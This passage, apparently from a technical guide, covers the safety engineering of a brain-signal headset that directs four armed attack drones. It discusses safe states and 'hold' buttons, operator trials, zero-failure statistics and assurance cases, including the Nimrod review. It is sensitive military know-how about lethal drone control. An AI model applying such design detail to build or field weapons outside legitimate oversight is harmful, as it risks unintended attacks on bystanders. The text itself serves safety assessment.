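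An attack is the hardest case because a doubtful signal, such as one from a loose electrode, can lead to harm whether the drones break off or continue. If they break off, the operator's unit may be left exposed to the vehicle the drones were about to stop. If they continue, the operator may be unable to call off the attack to save a bystander. Breaking off is usually the better default, since the operator can often order a second attack but can't undo the first. A commander defending a unit against an armoured column might reasonably choose otherwise. Someone has to make that choice before the mission because there won't be time to make it during the attack.

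After a diving drone passes the last point at which it can pull up, it no longer has a safe state. The designer can move that point closer to the target with a slower dive or a more agile drone, or give the drone an empty patch of ground to steer into.

Using a different safe state for each phase adds a new way to fail, because the software must identify the current phase correctly. If a drone is attacking but its software has classified the phase as surveying, it will enter the wrong safe state when a command is in doubt.

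### Cancelling, and a control that needs no decoder

The interface could announce "engage", wait three seconds and attack unless the operator cancels, instead of asking for confirmation. The operator would then need to do nothing when the command is right. But with 72 false activations an hour, the operator would have to cancel an attack every 50 seconds. Even if the operator noticed every one and the decoder detected 98% of the cancellations, one or two unintended attacks an hour would go ahead. If the operator were unconscious, distracted or cut off by jamming, all the attacks would go ahead.

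Cancellation works better as an addition to confirmation, so that an operator who meant "engage" and then sees a child can call off the attack. It should stay available until the drones can no longer break off and should not require confirmation.

The best way to cancel is probably a physical button that sends "hold" without using the headset or the decoder. "Hold" should take effect if it arrives from either the decoder or the button, while "engage" should require two signals. If the decoder misses 2% of "hold" commands and the operator fails to press the button correctly 1% of the time, both fail only once in 5,000 attempts, provided the failures are independent. A "hold" from either source should override an earlier "engage", and only a new order from the operator should restart the drones' attack.

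The button has to be somewhere the operator can find it without looking, perhaps on the rifle's grip. Operators also need to practise with it, since someone who has used only the headset for months may not think of the button in time. The button won't help if the radio link is down, because it reaches the drones over the same link as the headset.

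## Testing with operators in the loop

In a human-in-the-loop test, real operators use the interface and react to what the machine does. Engineers need to watch them to find out whether an operator will find the "hold" button in time, or will still read the confirmation prompt the fiftieth time it appears, because they can't work this out from a decoder's error rates.

### Why recordings aren't enough

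GUARDIAN, the brain-signal monitor, was tested on recordings, so halting one trial could not change the next. But a live operator whose "hold" has just failed may try too hard and distort the signal, making another miss more likely.

A decoder that misses 15% of "hold" commands will miss two in a row about 2% of the time if the attempts are independent. If frustration raises the miss rate on the second attempt to 40%, that rises to 6%. Tests on recordings can't show this difference because the people recorded weren't responding to the decoder.

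People who see what a decoder does with their signals can learn, with practice, to produce signals it decodes correctly, so recordings of people who never had that feedback may understate what a trained operator can do. If the decoder also adapts to the operator, an accuracy figure applies only to that person using that version of the decoder.

Operators also use an interface differently depending on how recently it made a mistake. After two false "return" commands, an operator may check the display after every order and stop watching the ground. After an hour without an error, the same operator may stop checking. The decoder's error rate can be the same in both cases, but the operator will probably take longer to notice the next false command after the error-free hour.

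A soldier directing drones has other tasks that a volunteer in a laboratory recording does not, such as watching for threats, answering the radio and remembering which drone is low on battery.

Testing should still start with recordings. They make comparisons fair because every decoder gets the same signals, and they let a team discard a bad decoder without wasting a soldier's time.

### From recordings to the field

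| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Which decoder makes fewer errors on the same signals | How operators react to those errors |
| Simulator | How operators notice and correct errors that would be deadly outside | The effects of real terrain, weather, radio links and fear |
| Real hardware on a closed range | Whether headset, radio and drones work together, and how long each step takes | How well operators cope when they have a whole mission to carry out |
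| Field exercise | Whether a unit can do its job with the interface | How often rare failures happen |

A simulator is the only safe place to see what operators do when a false "engage" starts an attack. Testers can make the same bystander appear at the same moment for every operator and can stop the run to ask questions. But a simulator's faults can change how people behave, as the missing nose dip did at the University of Graz.

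Simulation also lets researchers vary one thing at a time. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) varied the number of drones that people had to watch. Their 34 online participants watched seven-second clips of a swarm, reported the colour of a drone that vanished partway through, and rated their workload from 1 to 7. When the swarm had just shrunk by two drones, people tended to rate their workload at least as high as when it had been the smaller size all along. This effect disappeared when the swarm shrank by eight or more.

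Testers shouldn't assume that the operator's job has become easier if one of the four drones drops out. The evidence for this is thin, though, because the effects were modest and the participants gave no commands. The paper also suggests that designers could use large changes in swarm size to "shock" operators out of the leftover workload. This suggestion is doubtful, especially since several participants described sudden changes as stressful.

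Pilots have worn brain sensors in a simulator too. At the Estonian Aviation Academy, the company Cogitat tested a headset that tracks focus and issues no commands, according to *How can decoding brain waves help train pilots and surgeons?* (2025), an article from NATO DIANA, the alliance's programme for defence start-ups. Pilots could watch a video of their flight and see where their attention had slipped. Cogitat says its technology rose from 4 to 7 during the programme on the nine-point technology readiness scale, which measures how developed a technology is. The article doesn't say how many pilots took part or how often the headset misjudged their focus.

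Real hardware has problems that a simulator leaves out, such as poor fit. *Noninvasive Sensors for Brain−Machine Interfaces Based on Micropatterned Epitaxial Graphene* (Faisal, Do and colleagues, 2023) describes dry EEG sensors built for the back of the head, where hair gets in the way. Even on a wearer with hair only 5 millimetres long, the signal-to-noise ratio of the eight sensors ranged from 5 to 25 decibels, a hundredfold difference in power, compared with 30 decibels for each conventional gel sensor. The researchers attributed the variation to where each sensor sat and how hard the headband pressed on it, so the same headset could work well one day and badly the next.

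The wearer chose a command for a four-legged robot by looking at one of several labels that flickered at different rates, and the decoder identified the matching rhythm in the signal from the visual cortex. Average accuracy was 94% over six commands, compared with 17% for guessing, so the decoder clearly worked. But the article's main text doesn't give a false activation rate, the number of people tested, or the number of commands issued.

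The Australian Army tried the team's technology with soldiers at a training area in Canberra on 11 May 2022. Two sergeants directed the robot through augmented-reality headsets, and one of them could send it to six preset locations, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Brain waves control robot dog's moves* (2022). He had done eight two-hour sessions with the system but said he learned it in only a couple. The trial was meant to get soldiers thinking about how the army might use the technology. The article does not include a count of errors.

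Chin-Teng Lin, one of the researchers, told Defense One (2023) that users can move around while using the system. A second test was much closer to the drone operator's job. StatNano (2023) reports that the operator acted as a section commander in a simulated clearance of several buildings, directing both the robot and the soldiers following it. StatNano also presents the 94% as a share of gel sensors' accuracy, whereas Faisal and colleagues report it as the accuracy itself, so an assurance case should cite the original paper.

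Field exercises have also tested one operator with far more than four vehicles. DARPA's OFFSET programme held exercises roughly every six months, and one of its teams took part at five urban training ranges over four years, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). That team redesigned its software and user interface based on what it learned in the first three outdoor exercises, so the early results don't describe the system in the final exercise.

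A different team measured the workload of its two commanders, who worked in shifts, during that final exercise in November 2021 (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*). Each commander wore a virtual-reality headset and used hand controllers to choose tactics, such as watching a building. Software could pick suitable vehicles for the task. Oregon State University reports that commanders in the exercises rated their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. In the final exercise, an algorithm also estimated workload by combining measurements of mental, physical, speech and listening demands with a model of visual demand. It classified the commanders as overloaded in 3.2% of 12,181 estimates, and they completed their missions.

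The paper answers its title's question with "Yes!", which is fair for these conditions. But the commanders were trained members of the team's own staff, and they worked in a command centre, not on foot with a rifle. Printed tags represented bombs and people. The 3.2% is about 390 overload readings, which would matter much more if they came just as a robot was about to act than while it was driving down an empty street.

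### A test for the four drones

Suppose an army wants to know whether infantry could use the headset to direct the four drones. The following plan is a sketch, and its numbers would change with the mission.

The testers recruit 20 soldiers who did not help build the headset, from units that would use it. The group should include people with long hair and people with short hair, and everyone wears their normal helmet. The results include anyone who can't get the headset to work, because leaving them out would overstate how well it will work for a unit that has to equip everybody.

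Each soldier gets three hours of training with the headset, in addition to calibration, and three hours with a conventional control. Swarm Aero (2026), which makes software for directing mixed groups of unmanned vehicles, says that operators can run full missions after a few hours of exposure. Fixing the training time lets the testers check claims like this. The testers calibrate the headset once, then run missions two, five and ten days later to see how much drift matters. Halfway through each session, the soldiers take the headset off and put it back on.

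The conventional control is a pad with four buttons on the rifle's grip. It sends orders to the same drones through the same run-time monitor, and the soldier sees the same display. Every soldier uses both interfaces, and half start with the pad so that practice with the missions favours neither. Without this comparison, testers couldn't tell whether a soldier overlooked a bystander because of the headset or because the mission was too hard. The Dutch simulator trial of voice input included such a comparison. The Australian Department of Defence says operators normally control the robot with a hand-held console, so the Australian soldiers could have made a similar comparison.

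In each mission, the soldier surveys an area, responds to people who appear there, and sometimes attacks a dummy truck. The drones carry no explosives. "Engage" sends them towards the truck and turns on a lamp. A safety pilot can take over any drone.

The stressors are walking with a full pack, recorded gunfire and rotor noise, radio calls that soldiers must answer, and a night of little sleep, within limits that an ethics board has approved. Testers add these one at a time in the simulator to find out which cause errors, while soldiers in the field face several at once.

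Testers also inject faults by dropping, delaying or replacing the decoder's output. Every soldier should meet each of these at least once in the simulator:

- The interface drops a "hold" during an attack.
- The drones receive "return" when the soldier ordered "hold".
- A prompt asks the soldier to confirm an "engage" that they never ordered.
- A false "engage" gets past confirmation and starts an attack.
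- One drone loses its link, but the display still shows it as holding.

If testers inject faults too often, soldiers will expect them and become unusually watchful, but testers will learn little about recovery from too few. One compromise is to inject many faults in the simulator and only two or three per soldier in the field, where a false "engage" should stop at the prompt.

Establishing what the soldier intended is hard. If a screen instructs the soldier to order "hold", the intention is clear, but the soldier no longer has to decide anything. A better approach is to script events, such as people walking into the target area, that call for a particular command under rules the soldiers have learned. After the mission, each soldier watches a replay and marks every order they meant to give. Memory is unreliable, so testers should report disputed commands separately to avoid blaming the soldier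 for all of them.

### What to measure

| Measure | How testers get it |
|---|---|
| Wrong actions | Compare what the drones did with what the soldier intended, per order and per idle hour |
| Recovery time | Time the gap between the start of a wrong action and the drones' return to a safe state |
| Workload | Collect ratings every ten minutes and a questionnaire after each mission, and time the answers to radio calls |
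| Situation awareness | Freeze the simulator, hide the display, and ask where each drone is, what it is doing and whether it is selected |
| Reliance | Count how often soldiers accept false prompts, reject correct ones or switch to the backup button |

Testers should split recovery time into the time to notice an error and the time to correct it. If a soldier needs 1.5 seconds to notice that a "hold" command has failed, and a second "hold" takes two seconds to reach the drones, a drone diving at 20 metres per second travels 70 metres before the second command arrives. A clearer display would shorten the time to notice, while a faster decoder would shorten only the time to correct.

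The usual workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, in which people rate things like mental demand and frustration. Hunt and colleagues note that people complete it after the task, so software can't use it to adapt during a mission. A low score is also ambiguous, since a soldier may find the work easy because they have stopped checking what the drones are doing. Testers therefore need to measure situation awareness as well.

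Companies in the Pentagon's orchestrator contest try their software alongside operators in the field, ExecutiveGov reports. According to Newsroom America, the evaluation looked for technology that lets operators "task, manage and understand" autonomous systems. Testers can't judge understanding just by watching, because an operator who misunderstands the drones can still give the right order by luck.

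Reliance needs to be measured separately because a soldier who accepts 99% of prompts may be acting sensibly or carelessly, depending on how many prompts were correct. The share of false prompts that soldiers accept is more revealing, and this measured rate can replace the invented ones in the earlier confirmation example.

Before the first mission, the team should write down which results would make it reject the headset, because after months of work people can find an excuse for almost any single failure.

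### What zero failures can prove

Suppose each of the 20 soldiers gives 500 commands, and the drones never do the wrong thing. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n when n is large

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 commands, it gives an upper bound of 0.03%.

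But 500 commands from one soldier aren't 500 independent pieces of evidence. If the headset suits that soldier's head, it will probably work for most of the 500, and the next soldier may have a very different experience. A correlation within operators, ρ, measures how alike one person's results are. With m commands per person, the usual correction is:

effective sample = total commands ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

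With a correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size is 10,000 ÷ (1 + 499 × 0.05), or about 385. The upper bound is then 3 ÷ 385, or about 0.8%, 26 times the simple figure of 3 ÷ 10,000.

This adjustment is approximate because statisticians derived the correction for the uncertainty of an average, not for a count of zero. The correlation also can't be estimated from a test without failures, so the 0.05 has to come from other trials or from judgement.

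The bound also depends on how failures are spread among people. The 0.8% bound corresponds to a population in which the headset fails about 6% of the time for one soldier in seven and never for the rest. If failure rates vary more smoothly between people, the standard beta-binomial model gives a bound of about 0.24% with the same correlation. A cautious team would use 0.8%, because it is quite plausible that a headset works for most people and fails for a few.

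More commands from the same soldiers would hardly help, because 1,000 each would raise the effective sample only from 385 to 393. Testing 40 soldiers with 500 commands each would raise it to 771 and lower the bound to about 0.4%.

The bound is also looser for the commands that matter most. If only 50 of each soldier's 500 commands are "hold" during an attack, the test includes 1,000 such commands in total. With the same correlation, the effective sample is about 290 and the bound is about 1%.

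False activations need a separate calculation based on hours. If no false "engage" occurs in T hours of idle time, the upper bound on the rate is about 3 ÷ T per hour. If the 20 soldiers each wear the headset for five idle hours without a false "engage", the test can rule out a rate above roughly one in 33 hours, before any correction for differences between people. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 hours would take 3,000 idle hours with no false "engage".

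One failure raises the simple bound from about 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n. The team can't remove that failure from the count by fixing the software, because the earlier trials tested a different version.

Many demonstrations are far too small for such calculations. At a US Navy exercise in Key West in 2026, one operator directed a mixed group of air and sea vehicles, and Swarm Aero reports three live-fire hits out of three. A system that hit only 37% of the time would still hit all three targets in about one of every 20 sets of three shots. The hits also depend on the weapons, so they are weak evidence of how often the software misreads an order.

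A large number of measurements can be misleading too. Adams and colleagues collected 12,181 workload estimates, but from only two people. If each person provided about half, the same correction with a correlation of 0.05 gives an effective sample of about 40. The real correlation could well be higher, because a person's workload usually changes little from one moment to the next.

### Six gates before fielding

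A team also needs rules for when to move from one stage to the next. Samso Pericon proposed six readiness gates in her April 2026 paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium. She wrote them for headsets that estimate the operator's mental state, so the right-hand column gives versions adapted to the four drones.

| Gate | What it could require of the command headset |
|---|---|
| Laboratory feasibility | The decoder can separate the four commands from one another and from no command |
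| Multi-modal robustness | It still works when soldiers are moving and tired, and a second signal such as gaze can expose its errors |
| Trust-adaptive safety | Soldiers don't accept false prompts out of habit or give up on a headset that works |
| Cyber and neurocognitive resilience | Fake signals and false information about the operator's state don't start an attack |
| Operationally realistic validation | Soldiers complete missions in the field, and testers compare the results with the button pad |
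| Transition decision | Someone weighs the evidence and decides whether the headset goes further |

The paper lists the evidence that teams should collect, including workload, situation awareness, how often the fallback works and how well operators override the system. The list also includes the "false-adaptation rate", which would cover cases where software wrongly classifies an operator as overloaded and changes the display.

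The most useful requirement is to compare the brain-sensing interface with two simpler ones, a conventional interface and one that estimates workload without brain signals, for example from gaze or behaviour. Samso Pericon would keep the brain-sensing version for research, training or monitoring unless it is measurably better than both. By that standard, a headset that decodes "hold" 98% of the time should stay in the laboratory if soldiers do just as well with four buttons on a rifle.

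She gives no test results for her proposed gates and no evidence that systems that pass them work well in service. Intentional control through brain signals appears only in the last phase of her three-phase roadmap, as something to explore. The gates also have no numerical pass marks, so an army that adopted them would have to decide how many missed "hold" commands to allow.

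## Building the assurance case

By the end of its trials, a team has a list of hazards, tables of error rates, reports from people who attacked the headset, and hours of video. None of these shows by itself that soldiers can use the headset safely. The team must write an assurance case to explain how the results fit together, which questions they leave unanswered, and why the remaining risk is tolerable.

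### The parts of an argument

Every assurance case starts with a *claim*, a true-or-false statement such as "Operators can stop an attack in time". The *evidence* might be how quickly 20 soldiers stopped attacks in a simulator. The *argument* explains why that evidence supports the claim. Here, the argument could be that the simulated drones dive as fast as the real ones and the soldiers see the same display, so soldiers who were quick enough in the simulator should be quick enough in the field.

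The *context* limits the claim to particular people, equipment and places. An *assumption* is something the team relies on without proving it, for example that recorded gunfire distracts soldiers about as much as real gunfire. A *defeater* is a reason the claim might be false or its support too weak, for example that the operator may not have slept.

Teams often neglect the argument in an assurance case. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* is a guide to writing safety cases, the British name for assurance cases about safety, for British military aircraft. It draws on the work of Tim Kelly of the University of York, who holds that a case needs both argument and evidence, because an argument without evidence is unfounded and evidence without an argument is unexplained. A spreadsheet that links to 200 test reports is unexplained evidence, however good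 the reports are. The manual compares a safety case to a defence in court, except that the burden of proof lies with the defence.

Engineers must split a broad claim, such as "the headset is safe", into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. They often draw the result as a tree using Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols, but a table is enough for a short case.

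### A case for the four drones

The top claim is that misread orders create no unacceptable risk in the stated context. The context might be:

- The operators are infantry soldiers who have passed the training and calibrated their headsets within the last ten days.
- They direct four drones of one type, with one version of the software, inside an area the commander has approved.
- "Engage" requires an arming switch and a confirmation. "Hold" works from either the headset or a button on the rifle.
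- "Unacceptable" means more than one unintended attack in 10,000 hours of use. This figure is invented, and a real case would need limits for other kinds of harm too.

| Lower claim | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding: for each approved operator, errors stay within the limit for each command | Misses and substitutions for each soldier and command, and false activations per idle hour, over several days in the field | The decoder misses a third of one soldier's "hold" commands |
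| Operators: they notice a wrong action and stop it in time | Recovery times after injected faults, and the share of false prompts that soldiers accept | After an hour of correct prompts, soldiers accept an "engage" they never ordered |
| Safeguards: no single fault can start an attack or block every way of stopping one | Tests that disable each safeguard in turn, and an analysis of the parts they share | Jamming blocks "hold" from both the headset and the button |
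| Security: an attacker with the access in the threat model can't issue or alter an order | Reports from outsiders who tried, and records of who collected and changed the training data | A radio signal makes the headset output "engage" |
| Change: the headset in use performs as well as the one in the tests | Version records, a short check before each mission, and error logs from the field | An update changes a confidence threshold and nobody repeats the tests |

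The team also has to argue that these five claims are enough. It can do this by tracing every unsafe action in its hazard analysis to at least one of them. For example, an "engage" message that arrives after a "hold" message sent later falls under the safeguards claim. If an unsafe action doesn't fit any of the claims, the case has a gap.

The limit of one unintended attack in 10,000 hours shows how the evidence combines. In the planned trial, 100 idle hours without a false "engage" would put the upper bound at about 0.03 per hour. If the system is armed for one minute in each hour, and 11.8% of false activations also pass the confirmation step, as in the earlier example with shared causes, the rate of unintended attacks is:

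0.03 × 1/60 × 0.118 = 0.000059 per hour, or about one in 17,000 hours

That seems to meet the limit, but if false activations are ten times as common during the armed minute, the rate rises to one in 1,700 hours and the top claim fails. The team should therefore measure errors while the system is armed. The calculation also ignores differences between soldiers, and accounting for them would loosen the bound.

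Even one unintended attack per 17,000 hours of use may be too many. If 100 operators each use the headset for four hours a day, that rate would mean an unintended attack about every six weeks. Whoever sets the limit needs to know how many headsets the army plans to buy.

One of the defeaters in the table already succeeds. Because the headset and the button share a radio link, the claim about safeguards is false as written. The team could change what the drones do when they lose the link, or narrow the context to exclude places where jamming is likely. It could also leave the problem unfixed and record it in the case as a residual doubt. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case is incomplete until the team has dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

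The claims about decoding and operators deserve particular suspicion. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report for the US Navy, Kroll and Berzins (2022) argue that real-world performance is necessarily lower than test estimates because no data set covers everything that can happen. This is a sensible starting assumption, but "necessarily" is too strong because a team can test in harder conditions than it expects in the field. They also note that people who supervise automation often fail to correct it, partly because they lose skills they no longer practise.

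### Why a good average isn't enough

Suppose the decoder detects 98% of all "hold" commands in a test with 20 soldiers. The team can't conclude from this that it is safe for every operator, because the average would be the same if the decoder detected 99.5% of the commands from 19 soldiers and 69.5% of those from the twentieth.

This can happen with a whole group, as a medical example shows. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure that had very high reported accuracy. Men made up 93.6% of the patients in its training data, so the model could perform much worse for women without lowering the average much.

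*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of defeater, all of which could apply to the 98%. A rebutting defeater gives a reason why the claim is false, such as the soldier whose "hold" commands often fail. An undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence, such as that the testers may have left out soldiers who couldn't get the headset to work. An undercutting defeater challenges the step from evidence to claim, in this case because an average doesn't describe each person. The terms aren't settled, though. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) uses "undercutting" for evidence that is too weak for the confidence the claim needs.

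The team can repair the argument by testing each soldier before issuing a headset. A test of ten "hold" commands that allows no misses would catch the soldier in the example 97% of the time, but a soldier whose commands fail 5% of the time would still pass 60% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that a soldier's miss rate is below 5% takes about 60 commands without a miss, and soldiers would have to repeat the test as their signals drift.

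### AMLAS and the decoder

The University of York's AMLAS method helps a team build the part of the case that concerns a machine-learning component. It has six stages, which could apply to the headset as follows:

1. *Scoping.* The team decides which safety requirements the decoder has to meet. If a button can also send "hold", the decoder's own requirement may be less strict.
2. *Safety requirements.* The team turns these into things it can measure, such as the highest acceptable miss rate for "hold" and the conditions in which the decoder must achieve it.
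3. *Data.* The team specifies recordings that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Recordings of seated students would fail on relevance.
4. *Learning.* The team trains the decoder and tests it during development.
5. *Verification.* The team checks the decoder against the requirements, using separate data.
6. *Deployment.* The team installs the decoder in the headset and tests the two together.

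Each stage ends with a ready-made argument pattern, which the team fills in for its own system. A bad result at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

The second stage is probably the most valuable for an interface designer because it ties each measurement to a possible harm. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 matters less than misreading it as 70, although both count as one error. Likewise, confusing "survey" with "hold" matters less than confusing "hold" with "engage".

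The labels on the training data deserve attention in the third stage. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which a medical model made 30% fewer errors after specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. The headset's labels record what each soldier intended, which is harder to establish than what an image shows.

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component. It assumes that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct and leaves the wider case to show that they are. A decoder could therefore pass all six stages while taking two seconds to issue a "hold" command that the drones need within one. The guidance tells teams to consider what people contribute to the system, but it does not cover testing operators. It also focuses on models that finish learning before use, so it is less suited to a decoder that keeps adapting to its wearer.

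The method takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a system that brakes for pedestrians and reports that the process results in 34 pieces of safety evidence. A company of 100 soldiers would have 100 individually fitted decoders, and producing 3,400 pieces of evidence for them would be impractical. The team would instead have to assure the calibration procedure once, then check each fitted decoder with a short test.

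### Two frameworks for the wider system

Kroll and Berzins called assurance cases for AI "ad hoc" in 2022. Two later frameworks try to make them more systematic.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations that work with it, sets out a process that combines risk management with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. The top claim is that, within its defined scope, the system will do what it is meant to do without unacceptable risk throughout its life. This is broader than the top claim for the four drones. A headset that rejected every order would never start an unintended attack, but it would fail this claim because it would not do what it is meant to do. The paper's definition of harm also includes damage to the mission, so it covers a missed "engage" that leaves a unit exposed.

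The process has three phases. A team first defines its claims, the kinds of evidence it needs and how reviewers will judge them. It then tests and improves the system until the reviewers accept the case. Once the system is fielded, the team monitors it and reassesses it at regular intervals, after major changes and when new risks appear.

The framework could help an interface designer most by bringing separate reviews together. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that looks only for familiar software weaknesses and a safety board that checks only a robot's mechanical parts. Neither notices that a manipulated input could make the AI move the robot dangerously. Two teams could miss the radio attacks on EEG headsets in the same way if one checked the encryption and the other counted errors in undisturbed recordings.

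The framework doesn't set acceptable levels of risk, choose test methods or assign roles. Kapusta and colleagues deliberately left many details open so that programmes can incorporate their existing standards, and they acknowledge that practical use will require more detail. A designer who follows the framework will know that the case must define "unacceptable", but will still have to work out how many missed "hold" commands that definition allows.

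*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that developers discover many of an AI system's abilities and failures only after training. It sorts claims, arguments and evidence into types and offers templates for combining them. The evidence types include test results, expert judgement, formal proofs and field data. A designer can use the list to notice that a case contains many laboratory scores but no evidence from people who have used the headset outdoors.

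One of their argument types is comparative. The headset team might argue that soldiers using it cause no more unintended attacks than soldiers using a button pad. Lee and colleagues warn that the human or automated systems used as baselines often never had formal certification. The headset could therefore be no worse than the button pad and still be dangerous.

If a supplier updates a model without the system owner's control, an orchestrator that uses the model could begin to interpret orders differently while its assurance case still describes the old version. The team can avoid this by keeping a fixed copy of an openly available model, such as the one used in two of the Pentagon swarm bids.

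The paper's case study is a government system for evaluating tenders. Officials can take time to question a bid's ranking, whereas a soldier may have two seconds to cancel an attack. The designer of a military interface therefore has to supply most of the argument about timing and operators.

### Safe to operate and operated safely

Safety cases became widespread in British industry after a 1974 law set general goals for workplace safety instead of detailed rules. In 1988, an explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and Lord Cullen's inquiry led to regulations requiring safety cases offshore. Cullen saw a safety case as a way for an operating company to demonstrate "to itself" that its activities are safe.

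The Military Aviation Authority now requires a safety case for each type of aircraft on the UK's military register. Its definition of an air system includes remotely piloted aircraft and any ground equipment vital to their safe operation. If the four drones were on the register, their safety case would probably have to cover a headset that can stop their attack.

The top claim has two parts. "Safe to operate" concerns the condition and design of the aircraft, while "operated safely" concerns orders, supervision, training and where the aircraft flies. The second part could be false even when the equipment works perfectly, for example if a soldier last calibrated the headset in spring.

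The manual's worked example shows how precise a claim must be. A unit whose trainees fly cannot truthfully claim that all its aircrew are qualified. The manual suggests claiming instead that everyone is either qualified or under instruction from a qualified instructor. Similarly, the drone unit's case should state which commands a trainee may give and who watches the trainee.

Some evidence also depends on work that people have to keep doing. A pilot's logbook supports the claim that the pilot is in practice only if a supervisor checks it regularly. For the headset, a rule that soldiers must test "hold" before each mission is weak evidence without records showing that they do.

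The operator's organisation must show that each risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. In British safety practice, the second condition means that any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth, so meeting a numerical limit may not be enough. If a cheap button would halve the number of failed "hold" commands, the team needs a good reason to leave it out.

The Military Aviation Authority deliberately provides no template, because people could fill one in without thinking hard about their own system. This conflicts with AMLAS and with Lee and colleagues, since ready-made arguments are a large part of what they offer. These patterns help a team writing its first case, because it will otherwise forget things. But Kelly warns that organisations should worry when all their safety cases start to look the same.

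### The Nimrod safety case

In 2006, the Royal Air Force lost Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan after a fire on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's October 2009 review concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, run back along the fuselage and entered a bay that contained a very hot air pipe. The crew had flown the aircraft correctly and, on this account, no part had failed. STPA is meant to anticipate this kind of accident.

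The Nimrod's safety case, completed by 2005, had been the best opportunity to find the danger. The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists what was wrong with it, including these errors:

| What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| The bay had a system to detect and put out fires | It had neither |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
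| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

Aircrew could have corrected the statement about the pipe, and mechanics the one about leaks. But operators at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, didn't know the original safety case existed. The full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. The contractor's reports had left more than 30% of the hazards unclassified and 40% open.

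Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The central problem was that every organisation involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. They therefore thought they were only recording what they already knew. Those 30 years were evidence, but they showed only that fuel and heat had not yet met in this way, not that the design was sound. Six months without a false attack would be even weaker evidence that a headset is safe.

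Kapusta and colleagues define an assured system as one where the relevant people have enough confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case. The Nimrod also shows a risk in this definition, because the organisations behind the aircraft had plenty of confidence. The framework requires grounds for that confidence, but someone still has to check whether those grounds are true.

### Arguing against one's own case

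Haddon-Cave found that safety cases in general, not only the Nimrod's, tend to argue that an aircraft is safe instead of examining what could make it unsafe, and so become "self-fulfilling prophesies". *CoDefeater* (2024) connects this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, and cites the Nimrod as an example. A team that expects soldiers to find the "hold" button might dismiss it as bad luck when three of them miss it.

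This bias can affect any safety work, but assurance cases are especially vulnerable because their writers know the conclusion before they start. A developer that needs a contract has a further reason to reach that conclusion. However, putting the argument in writing at least gives other people something specific to challenge.

One remedy is for independent reviewers to challenge the case. Kelly argues that safety cases can't work unless some people are as good at criticising them as others are at writing them. Britain's military regulator is separate from the organisations that write the cases, so nobody approves their own argument.

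Independent scrutiny of the Nimrod safety case also failed. Haddon-Cave cited Major Holden, a former railway inspector, who had complained that audits follow paper trails and seldom examine whether the safety case itself is adequate. Reviewers need enough knowledge to question the substance and enough access to inspect the system itself. A reviewer who only confirms that a test report exists won't notice, for example, that GUARDIAN's published settings don't fit its results.

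The other remedy is to write defeaters into the case. *Assurance 2.0* compares defeaters to hazards, and reviewers should search the argument for them as engineers search a system for hazards. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists personal bias among the possible sources of doubt.

Defeaters help only if they are specific. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) found that some published defeaters amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work". The paper proposes a standard card for each defeater. The card records which claim the doubt affects, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, what the team did about it and what risk remains.

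In one example, a drone combines radar, a camera and radio position reports to avoid other aircraft. The safety case assumed that the sensors would back one another up. In glare or partial cloud, the sensors disagreed and the drone switched between avoiding an aircraft and ignoring it. It took evasive action late in two of eight test flights. A similar problem would arise if a headset and wristband both misread a running soldier.

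The card also counts a delay of more than 1.5 seconds as a breach of a two-second limit, with no explanation. A good format makes such gaps easier to spot but doesn't guarantee good reasoning.

Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team fills its case with minor doubts, answers them all and omits the serious ones. The headset team could write a page about battery life and nothing about soldiers who accept prompts out of habit. People outside the team should therefore write some of the defeaters.

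The evidence for the cards is still preliminary. Gohar and colleagues worked through two case studies themselves and left user studies for later. *CoDefeater* used two case studies to examine how well language models find defeaters. Such studies can show whether a model suggests plausible doubts, but finding more doubts doesn't necessarily make a system safer.

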